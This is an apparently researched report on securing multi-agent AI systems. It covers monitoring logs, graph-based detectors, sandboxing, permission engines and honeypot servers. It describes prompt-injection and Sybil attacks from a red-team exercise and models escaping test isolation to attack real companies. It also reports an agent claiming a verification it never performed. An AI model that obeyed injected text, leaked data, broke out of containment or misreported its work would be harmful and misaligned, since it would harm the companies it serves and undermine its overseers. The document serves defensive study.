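Pinning also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes, until somebody checks the new version. For that reason, Trail of Bits combines pinning with a company-run marketplace, where known people decide which skills to admit and when to update them. This suits a company that uses thirty skills, but if an agent needs a new translator within seconds, waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of an open ecosystem.

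Repeating the check limits how long a change can go unnoticed. If a provider makes its agent harmful at a random moment and the company tests it every Monday, the harmful version runs for three and a half days on average before the next test. That test may still miss the change, and a change that lasts only a few hours would usually be over before any test ran.

The check closest to the event happens at run time, when the agent's harness examines a file or program just before the agent opens or installs it. VirusTotal (2026) describes two small experiments that let agents consult its malware records as they work. With AIR's skill, such a check would examine whatever the outside page supplied that day. It would still make the same kinds of mistakes as any other scanner, and it has to decide before the agent can continue.

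### Monitoring an admitted agent

Monitoring starts with an action log. A useful one records each action's time, tool, data sent, destination and result, along with the message that led to the action. The company's harness can record all this for its own purchasing agent, including anything an installed skill makes the agent do. For the remote translator, the harness can record only what the two agents sent each other.

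The log has to include actions as well as answers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that an attacker can influence which tools an agent uses while its final answer stays harmless, so a filter on answers would detect nothing. Unit 42's financial assistant, for example, returned the requested news summary and also bought ten shares.

The harness, not the agent, should write the log. In a test by Microsoft researchers, one agent reported completing a verification that did not appear in the system's records.

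The company then compares the log with an expected pattern. In an ordinary translation job, the purchasing agent might send one contract, and the translator might ask one or two questions about terminology and return one document. A fixed rule could raise an alarm if the translator asks about prices, if the conversation runs to ten turns or if the purchasing agent opens a file unrelated to the contract. Such rules are easy to explain, and nothing the translator says can change them, but they catch only behaviour that somebody foresaw. A statistical detector learns from past jobs what is normal and flags whatever is rare. It can detect an unforeseen attack, but it will also flag harmless jobs that are unusual, such as the company's first contract in Finnish.

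Continuous monitoring worsens the problem of false alarms, because every action is another chance for one. Suppose an honest agent takes 200 actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, independently of one another. The agent will cause an average of two false alarms a day, and has an 87% chance of causing at least one on any given day. If a single alarm blocked an agent, nearly every honest agent would be blocked within two days. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence over many actions, or respond to a weak alarm with a mild measure, such as asking an employee to approve the next payment.

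### Anomalies in the graph of messages

Some attacks look normal in each agent's log and become visible only when someone compares several logs. A graph-based detector represents each agent as a point and each message as an arrow from sender to receiver. A translation agent that usually exchanges messages only with the purchasing agent would stand out if it began writing to the agents that handle payments and personnel files.

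G-Safeguard, a research system from 2025, applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. It turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A graph neural network then adjusts each agent's numbers according to those of the agents it communicates with, and classifies every agent as normal or compromised. The system then cuts the links through which compromised agents could influence the others. The tests covered planted instructions, corrupted memories and attacks through tools. Because the network learns from labelled examples of attacks, it may do worse on an attack unlike any of them.

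BlindGuard, from the same year, tries to avoid this weakness by training only on normal conversations, without examples of real attacks. It distorts the numbers that represent some of the normal agents and learns to tell those agents from the rest. It assesses each agent alone, together with its neighbours and against the whole group. The detector still depends on its artificial distortions resembling what real attackers do.

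SentinelAgent uses a language model as the overseer. It builds a graph of the agents' actions as they happen and looks for problems in a single agent, in an exchange between two agents or along a chain of exchanges. Checking the chain matters when every step is harmless by itself, as when one agent reads a personnel file, a second summarises it and a third sends the summary outside the company. Its designers demonstrated SentinelAgent on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft. As with the model that judges Agent Cards, an attacker may try to influence the overseer through the text it reads.

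These systems suit a team of agents run by one organisation, because that organisation can see all the messages. In an open ecosystem, the company sees only its own exchanges with the translator, and the provider sees the rest. A marketplace that relays all the messages could build the whole graph, but it could also read everyone's confidential contracts. Recording only who wrote to whom and when would protect the contents, but the detector would lose the text that G-Safeguard and BlindGuard rely on.

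A detector also needs normal behaviour to be more common than attacks in the behaviour it uses for comparison. If an attacker controls or has persuaded most of a translator's contacts, an honest agent may look unusual.

### When attackers capture the checks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, and the models they ran on ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class versions. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and make payments. They also voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. Most had been active for weeks when the researchers, playing the attacker, began their tests.

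One test exploited the agents' habit of checking claims with one another. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, a step that required no special access. Each wrote to a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it, so a victim that asked for confirmation got it from the attacker. Many agents complied. One listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Some refused, and one of them said that agreement among several senders did not prove their authority.

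This is a Sybil attack on verification rather than on scores. It exploits caution, because an agent that never checked claims would have had no reason to contact the false witnesses.

In another test, the researchers persuaded one agent to post a false warning about a second agent and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. A detector that looked for the agent least like its neighbours might well have flagged this one, even though it was right. Because the attacker never posted anything, only the falsely accused agent's record suffered.

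Two further tests show how viewing the whole network can help. In the first, a single message asked an agent to send back its owner's private wallet data and pass the request to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent saw only one odd request, but a chain of nearly identical messages would be easy to recognise in a graph.

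The second attack would be harder to recognise. The attacker asked one agent to welcome another and report back on that agent's setup. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message, so the victim saw no sign that the attacker was involved. Over five messages, the victim disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. A detector that compared only the wording of messages could easily miss the connection. It would need to trace where the request came from and where the answers went, as the added records in Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

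A few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages without being told to. One agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. But the false accusation had spread through the same forum and votes, so the agents had no reliable way to tell whether a warning was true.

These were demonstrations on one platform, and Microsoft Research gives no overall success rates or false-alarm rates for possible defences. It recommends recording which agents communicated with whom, tracing across agents, limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, and quarantining suspected outbreaks. It also recommends testing whether supposedly separate witnesses are independent. The purchasing agent could apply a simple version of this last recommendation by never confirming a translator's claims with anyone the translator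 suggested. It would instead ask a party the company had chosen beforehand, if it knew of one that could answer.

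## Sandboxing and the limits on what an untrusted agent can reach

A sandbox limits what a program or agent can reach. Unlike a monitor, it works against attacks that nobody has recognised. If a translation skill can open only one contract and has no network connection, even a malicious version can't read personnel files or send the contract to a competitor.

The trial runs described earlier use sandboxes to find out what a program does, whereas during real work a sandbox limits the damage the program can do. A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, network connections and credentials, as well as the money it spends and the other agents it calls. A gap in one restriction can undo another. For example, an agent without a network connection can still leak a contract if it is allowed to call an agent that has a connection.

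Many agents start with almost no limits on what they can reach. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which an agent can call any tool at any time and use all the data, even after an attacker has taken it over. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires.

### Whose machine does the work

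How much the company can restrict depends on where the untrusted part runs.

| Case | Example | What the company can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code on the company's machine | An installed translation skill | Everything the code can reach |
| The company's own agent reading untrusted material | The purchasing agent reading an Agent Card or a translation | What the agent may do afterwards, and where data may go |
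| A remote agent on its provider's machine | The translation agent | Only what the company sends, the authority it grants and what the reply may trigger |

Isolating the machine helps most with the skill. It does little for the purchasing agent, because a planted instruction can misuse the abilities the agent needs for its job, reading contracts and placing orders. Nothing the company installs on its own computers affects what the remote translator does with a contract after receiving it.

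Researchers met a similar difficulty in earlier work on mobile agents, programs that move between computers with their code and data. In *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Oey, Warnier and Brazier treat protecting the host computer and protecting the agent as separate problems. An administrator can protect a host from a visiting agent with a sandbox, in which a security manager intercepts each action and checks it against a policy. Protecting the agent from a malicious host is much harder, because the host controls everything the agent runs on and can read its data, alter its code or delete the agent.

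The available remedies were partial. An agent's owner could sign a digital fingerprint of the code so that the next host would notice a change. The agent couldn't carry its own signing key, because a malicious host could copy it. Encrypting the data so that only the owner could read it also prevented the agent from using it. If the agent checked whether the host was cheating, the host could change the agent's code to skip the check.

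The purchasing agent sends out a contract rather than a copy of itself, but the contract faces the same risks. Encrypting it in transit doesn't hide it from the translator, who has to read it. A fingerprint can't verify the translation, which is a new text, because the company has no approved version to compare it with.

Oey and colleagues considered trusted hardware the strongest remedy. A tamper-resistant chip can produce a fingerprint of a computer's hardware and software, which a visitor can compare with that of a version it trusts. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) surveys a later approach, in which the hardware protects a running program and its data from the machine's operator. A translation provider could use such hardware to prove which software received the contract. Somebody would still have to inspect that software, because the proof would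 be equally valid for a program that kept copies. The contract would also leave the protected area if the program sent it to a language model elsewhere.

Without such hardware, the company's best protection is to send less information. A translator doesn't need to know the supplier's name or the prices. The harness could replace each with a label, such as NAME-1 or PRICE-4, and restore the originals in the translation. A dishonest provider could still sell the rest of the contract, but it would be worth less to a competitor.

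### Containers, small virtual machines and WebAssembly

A skill, by contrast, runs where the company can isolate it. Programs normally open files and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main isolation technologies differ in how directly an untrusted program can reach the host's kernel.

A container is a group of ordinary processes. The kernel gives them a separate view of the system and a limited share of its resources. Containers are lightweight because they share the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine.

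gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls, handles them in its own code and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains. An attacker therefore has far less of the host's kernel to work with. However, gVisor doesn't support every system call, so some programs that run in an ordinary container won't run in it.

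A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Conventional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory, so Amazon developed Firecracker for its Lambda service, which runs many customers' programs on shared hardware. According to AWS, a Firecracker virtual machine starts in under 125 milliseconds on one type of server. It has almost no virtual devices, which helps keep it small and leaves an attacker fewer components to exploit. The design excluded graphics chips, so it wouldn't suit a skill that needs one to run its own model.

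WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A small runtime executes the program and gives it access to files and other resources through a defined interface. The protection depends on how well the runtime restricts the program. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) examined two runtimes and found that in some respects they controlled resource use less well than the container system Docker. A hostile program could slow down the host and other programs running on it.

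| Technology | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | 10–30% slower disk access in one set of measurements, and 5–10% overhead when enforcing processor limits |
| gVisor | A limited part of the kernel's functions | Slower disk and network use, with little effect on pure computation; some programs don't run |
| Firecracker | Hardware and the software that manages the virtual machine | A separate kernel for each machine; few supported devices |
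| WebAssembly | The runtime and whatever its interface exposes | Programs must suit the format; limits on resource use can be weak |

The container measurements come from *Empowering WebAssembly with Thin Kernel Interfaces* (2023), which cites an earlier study of Docker, and the gVisor overhead figures come from gVisor's *Production guide*. This overhead would matter for a busy database, but a translation skill spends most of its time waiting for a language model, so an eighth of a second to start a separate virtual machine seems an acceptable delay when running a stranger's code.

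Whoever runs a sandbox built with any of these technologies must still decide which files and connections to allow. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a program inside gVisor can still read and write the files that its owner has made available, and can still use the network. If the company gives a malicious skill its whole contracts folder and an open connection, the skill can steal the contracts without escaping the sandbox.

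Agents do sometimes escape their sandboxes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the subject, including one in which researchers built containers with known kinds of weakness and found that capable frontier models could find and exploit them. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in three widely used coding agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

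### A connection that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found cases in which models had reached real systems without having to break out of the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

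Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and obtained several hundred rows from a live database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after it was unable to abort its task.

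That last incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, learned of the open connection only in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the intended isolation had been in place.

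A sentence in a prompt can't restrict what an agent is able to reach, and this one may have made matters worse, because the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later also faulted the models for tending to explain away evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that its boundary is missing.

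The models in these exercises were told to attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the cases are poor evidence of how often an ordinary purchasing agent would stray. They are much better evidence that configuration errors can go unnoticed, since two specialist companies missed an open connection for months. A company can test its own sandbox from the inside by trying to open a forbidden file, contact a blocked address and use an expired credential, and it should repeat the test after every change. Decoy servers need the same check because they are designed to attract attackers.

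Closing an agent's internet connection isn't always possible. The purchasing agent needs one to reach translators and suppliers, so the company has to limit what the agent can do with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

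### Narrower permissions

A credential can be narrow in scope and short in duration. The company could give the purchasing agent a key that lets it only read this one contract and expires after ten minutes, instead of a password for the whole document server. A key stolen an hour later would no longer work. Rashidi reviews one research system that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. Another system gives MCP servers permission lists like those for phone apps and derives the lists automatically from each server's code.

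The company can restrict the agent's network access by listing the addresses it may contact and blocking all others. Listing forbidden addresses instead would require somebody to foresee every dangerous one. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Researchers tested 1,709 of them from the code-sharing site GitHub and found ways round 69% to 98.6%, depending on the kind of bypass. Even a good list of permitted addresses has to include the translator's, so it can't stop the purchasing agent from telling the translator the highest price the company would pay.

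Spending limits need to cap the agent's total spending as well as each payment. If the agent may pay up to €100 at a time with no daily limit, fifty payments of €100 would cost the company €5,000.

Companies often set permissions too broadly because narrow ones are a nuisance. One team in Rashidi's review examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users commonly had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

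*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine intended to avoid that choice. The engine checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule permits. For the translation job, the rules might let the purchasing agent read one contract, message one translator and place an order with one supplier for up to €5,000.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the job proceeds. A separate program uses logic rather than a language model to check whether each change would permit any new action. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval. For example, the translator might reply that the job requires a €500 terminology licence. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule allowing the payment, the checking program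 will detect the new permission and can send it to an employee for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agents remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every new permission. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes to them needed approval.

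Limits like these matter even with recent models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attempted injections in which all 13 frontier models followed injected instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The paper's method, which limits the authority agents pass to one another, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

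Progent lets the model read untrusted text and then restricts what the model can do. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps that text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models.

The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program for the whole job. For the Portuguese contract, the program might fetch the document, send it to the translator, extract the notice period from the reply, and place the order if the period is sixty days or less. The quarantined model extracts the notice period. It has no tools, so if the reply contains an instruction to buy shares, the model cannot carry it out, and the program contains no step for buying them.

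An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's policies. One policy might allow the contract's text to go to the translator but prevent the company's price limit from going to anyone outside.

Such policies are hard to write for an open ecosystem. The purchasing agent found the translator's address on a stranger's Agent Card, so an otherwise sensible rule against sending confidential documents to addresses from untrusted sources would block the translator and every other unknown provider. Either somebody has to approve the address, or the company has to accept that untrusted text determines where its contract goes.

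CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, but one of them put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The third agent sent the summary to both the colleague and the outsider.

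The fix splits every request into instructions and data, and hides the data from the receiving agent's privileged model. An interpreter enforces this by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with the two-part requests. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the attacks and GPT-5.5 followed none, though stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

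A company can use this method among its own agents. It can also send a remote translator a request that separates instructions from data, but it can't make the provider's agent keep them separate, and it can't see whether the agent does.

### How much useful work is lost

Most of the tests above favour defences that fix the plan or the permissions early. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the shop's website first asks the agent to log in. Many instructions in outside material are harmless ones like this, which the agent has to follow to finish the job.

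| Model | No defence: tasks completed / attacks succeeding | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 38% | 7% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% / 21% | 25% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% / 12% | 13% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The first figure in each cell comes from runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped every attack but prevented the agents from completing any task, because its plan couldn't change once started. Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long jobs until it had blocked almost everything useful. The researchers had told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so the figures don't show how much occasional help from an employee would improve task completion.

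The models in the table are old, and newer ones seem to work better with CaMeL on tasks that suit it. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

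The security figures also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted instructions, using only feedback on which attempts had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the attack success rate against one filter from zero to 28%. Progent held up better, with 7.7% of attacks succeeding compared with 52.4% with no defence, and it reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

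Users can reduce the risk by making specific requests. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request let outside material determine the action, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user had named the action. "Translate this contract and report the notice period" is therefore safer than "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", and easier to turn into a fixed plan.

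### The translation with and without limits

These defences suit the purchasing agent's job fairly well because the company knows most of the steps in advance. The table covers the case where the company has isolated any skill it installs, set narrow permissions, replaced names and prices with labels, and kept the translator's reply out of the plan.

| What happens | Without limits | With limits |
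|---|---|---|
| A malicious translation skill looks for other files | It can read whatever the purchasing agent can read and send it out | It finds one contract and no network connection |
| The remote translator asks for the company's highest price | The purchasing agent may answer | A policy stops the price limit from leaving the company |
| The reply contains an instruction to make another purchase | The purchasing agent may obey | The plan has no such step, and no rule permits the payment |
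| The provider sells a copy of the contract | The buyer learns the names, prices and terms | The buyer learns the terms |
| The translator misstates the cancellation clause | The company orders on false terms | The company still orders on false terms, unless somebody checks |

The false translation is not blocked because it requires no forbidden action. The translator is allowed to receive the contract and return an English text, and the purchasing agent is allowed to place the order. Shi and colleagues explicitly state that Progent does not cover attacks that affect only text. In CaMeL, the false notice period can't add a step to the program, but it can affect which of the existing steps the program takes. If the longest acceptable notice period is sixty days, changing ninety to thirty causes the program to place an order it would otherwise have rejected.

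*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data rather than instructions. About half succeeded against agents running on GPT-5.2. CaMeL reduced the rate to 25.0% without data-flow policies and to 23.1% with its normal policies. Only its strict setting, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped all the attacks. Under that setting, an order counts as depending on the translator if the agent used the notice period to decide whether to place it, even when the order contains none of the translator's words.

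A strict policy would hold the order until an employee approved it. This prevents an automatic mistake, but an employee who can't read Portuguese couldn't check the translation and might approve the order after seeing the same "thirty days" that misled the agent.

The company could protect the number by replacing it with a label before sending the contract, as it does with prices. The translator would then see NUMBER-7 instead of ninety and couldn't turn it into thirty. But the translator could still swap two labels, or change when the company can cancel by leaving out the words "only at the end of a contract year".

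To catch that omission, someone has to compare the meaning of the two texts. The company could pay a second translator, chosen independently, to translate only the cancellation clause, or ask a lawyer who reads Portuguese. Either would add cost and delay to a €60 job, so the company might reserve the check for large orders, or relax it as it gains experience with the provider.

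## Honeypot agent servers and what they have recorded

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use, made to look worth attacking so that its operator can record whoever attacks it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the practice to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

A honeypot agent server is a decoy MCP or A2A server with no real function. A honeytoken is a smaller decoy, such as a fake password or document, that raises an alert when somebody uses or opens it. Most of the decoys described below imitate MCP servers or the software that connects agents to models, and none imitates an A2A agent.

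Unlike a sandbox, which holds a program the company has chosen to run, a decoy receives uninvited visitors. Some of them will try to use it to reach other systems, so a decoy often needs a sandbox around it.

Decoys give some evidence of what attackers use agents for, because they record attacks that real people chose to make. Laboratory tests of a company's own agents measure what the agents can do. Unlike a tester, a decoy's operator doesn't know which agents took part, what instructions they had or how many misbehaved.

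A decoy server is unlikely to expose a malicious translation provider, because customers come to the provider and it has no need to probe other servers. A honeytoken might expose it. A customer could put a fake password for a supplier's website in a test contract and send that contract to only one translator. If somebody later tries the password, either the translator leaked the contract or an outsider stole it from the translator. If nobody tries it, the translator may still have leaked the contract, since a competitor who bought it for its prices would have no reason to log in.

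### One visit to an MCP decoy

Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* provides the code for a small decoy that poses as an internal server called "vault". The decoy follows the same sequence of messages as a real MCP server and alerts its operator at each of the steps below.

| Visitor's request | What the decoy returns | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open a session | A server name and version number | The visitor's internet address and the name of its software, which may be false |
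| List the tools | Two fake tools, for reading secrets and querying a database | The visitor is exploring |
| Call the secrets tool | Fake credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS | Which secret the visitor wanted |
| Call the database tool | A message that access is denied | The query the visitor tried to run |

The refusal in the last row is deliberate. The visitor will probably take it for an ordinary security control, and the operator already has the query by then. A visitor that lists the tools may only be taking an inventory, but searching the database for administrators' email addresses reveals what it is looking for.

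The fake credentials can be honeytokens, which raise a second alert when anyone tries them on AWS. If the thief uses them from another machine, this alert can reveal that machine too.

The decoy returns fixed text and never runs a query or command, so a visitor has little to take over. However, its alerts contain text that the attacker wrote. If the company passed these alerts unfiltered to a language model that sorts security alerts, an attacker could hide a prompt injection in a database query.

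### Three places to put a decoy

A standalone public decoy is open to anyone who scans the internet. It suits researchers who want to study attackers in general, but a company can't use it to find out whether anybody has entered its own network.

The second option is to add decoy tools to a working server. *HoneyMCP*, an open-source add-on, calls them "ghost tools". A server with a real calculator and weather service might also list fake tools for retrieving cloud passwords and running system commands. A language model can invent more ghost tools to suit the server. When a visitor calls one, the add-on returns fake data and records the call's arguments and the session's earlier tool calls. By default, it then blocks all tools for the rest of the session.

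Ghost tools could catch a hijacked agent. If the purchasing agent read a planted instruction to collect passwords, the fake password tool would be an obvious one to call. But honest users can trigger them too. In HoneyMCP's demonstration of an attack, a user asks Claude to use the fake tool to show some AWS credentials. An employee who had noticed the tool in the list might make the same request in good faith, and would lose access to the real tools.

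The third option is a decoy entry in an agent's configuration. A developer's agent keeps a file listing the MCP servers it can use, and an intruder on the developer's computer may read that file to find other systems to enter. Zeltser plants the "vault" server among the real entries. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* announces a ready-made entry, so a company doesn't need to run its own server. The user can choose to be alerted to any connection, which suits places where nobody uses MCP, or only when a visitor calls a tool.

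The developer's own agent reads the same file, so it will connect to the decoy and raise an alarm at the start of every session unless the developer disables the entry.

| Placement | Honest contact to expect | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public server | Search engines, researchers and curious agents | Studying attackers in general |
| Decoy tool on a working server | Users and agents that choose the wrong tool | Detecting hijacked or misused agents |
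| Decoy entry in a configuration file | The developer's own agent | Detecting an intruder on the developer's computer |

### Does contact show malice?

The main argument for honeypots is that nobody has a legitimate reason to interact with one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that any interaction is suspicious and that alerts have a false-positive rate near zero.

This is convincing for a well-hidden internal decoy, because no search engine can reach a fake server that exists only in a file on one developer's laptop, and no employee needs it. As with other detectors, most alarms could still be false if honest mistakes are more common than intrusions, but a hidden decoy should raise few enough alarms that the company can investigate each one.

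An agent can also contact a hidden decoy without anyone intending harm. In an example from Thinkst, an organisation had disabled MCP in its programming software, but the agent read the configuration file anyway and wrote its own commands to contact the decoy. The organisation would presumably want to know about this even though there was no attacker.

The argument is much weaker for public decoys, because honest parties may contact them too. The search of millions of domains for Agent Cards would have reached any decoy among them, as would Lane's survey of published cards. An honest purchasing agent might also send a contract to a public A2A decoy that advertised translation.

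Records from public decoys show that most visitors do little. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that appeared to offer free use of language models by mistake. In four weeks from late October 2026, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three-quarters of the requests only checked what the servers offered, for example by asking which models were available, and about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Operators of public decoys therefore need to look at what visitors did after connecting.

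### From SSH servers to MCP servers

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research report an early attempt to count attacking agents. They imitated a poorly protected server that accepts logins through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. They placed the decoy at 10 internet addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested government or defence work, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

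To separate agents from ordinary attack programs, they planted instructions in the login message, some files and the output of common commands, which a simple program would ignore but an agent might follow. They then used reply times to separate agents from people, since their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. They counted a visitor that followed an instruction as a possible agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

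In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible agents. One visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the decoy had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, 3 of which had passed both tests.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks on the internet, deployed decoy MCP servers in 2025. One version required no login, another required a key, and a third imitated a developer's server with an exposed key, to see whether anybody would use the key. Visitors found every decoy within days, but none tried an attack specific to MCP. GreyNoise concluded that attackers had noticed MCP servers but were not yet pursuing them.

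That had changed by the following summer. OffSeq, a security platform, has published a summary of an MCP honeypot that unnamed researchers ran from May to July 2026 without requiring a login. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 of them communicated with it over MCP, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 system commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Nineteen were looking for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container. Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on AWS, in two cases to run language models at the account holder's expense.

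| Decoy | Period | Contact | Closer signs of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH server at 10 addresses | About three months, reported in January 2025 | 8,130,731 attempts | 8 possible AI agents |
| The same project's running total | To early 2026 | Over 21 million attempts | 14 possible AI agents, 3 confirmed |
| MCP servers in three configurations | 2025 | Found within days | No attacks specific to MCP |
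| MCP server without a login | May to July 2026 | About 1,000 sources, 596 using MCP | 24 sources exploited it |

About 2.4% of the sources that reached the 2026 decoy exploited it, or 4% of those that used MCP. A company that treated every contact as an attack would have overstated the number of attackers about fortyfold. The summary reports that activity grew from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July, but a few busy sources could account for much of that increase.

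### Attacks on agent servers and attacks by agents

The 24 sources attacked a server built for agents, but OffSeq's summary doesn't show that they were agents. A person or an ordinary script can also attack an MCP server, and an agent can attack a server unrelated to AI.

| Attacker | Ordinary server | Agent server |
|---|---|---|
| Person or script | Nearly all the detected traffic on the SSH decoy | Attackers who installed cryptocurrency miners through MCP settings |
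| Probably an agent | The three confirmed visitors to the SSH decoy | A 94-action intrusion on an AWS decoy |

The cryptocurrency case comes from Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which describes decoys imitating popular AI software. One of the imitated products, LiteLLM, passes requests to language models and can connect to MCP servers. It has a function for testing a new MCP server before saving its settings, and a flaw in that function let attackers run any command they put in the settings. They used the flaw to install the miner, then returned a valid MCP greeting so that the test would appear to succeed. The attackers clearly knew how MCP worked, but that knowledge could have been built into a script.

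Fast, automated theft doesn't prove that an agent was responsible either. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys that held AWS honeytokens. Over six days, one operator using six machines stole 53 of them and tried each one on AWS's cheapest language model within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator's script requested well-known file names, including those of MCP configuration files, and identified itself as AI companies' web crawlers. A decoy that classified visitors by the names they gave would have recorded this one operator as several AI crawlers.

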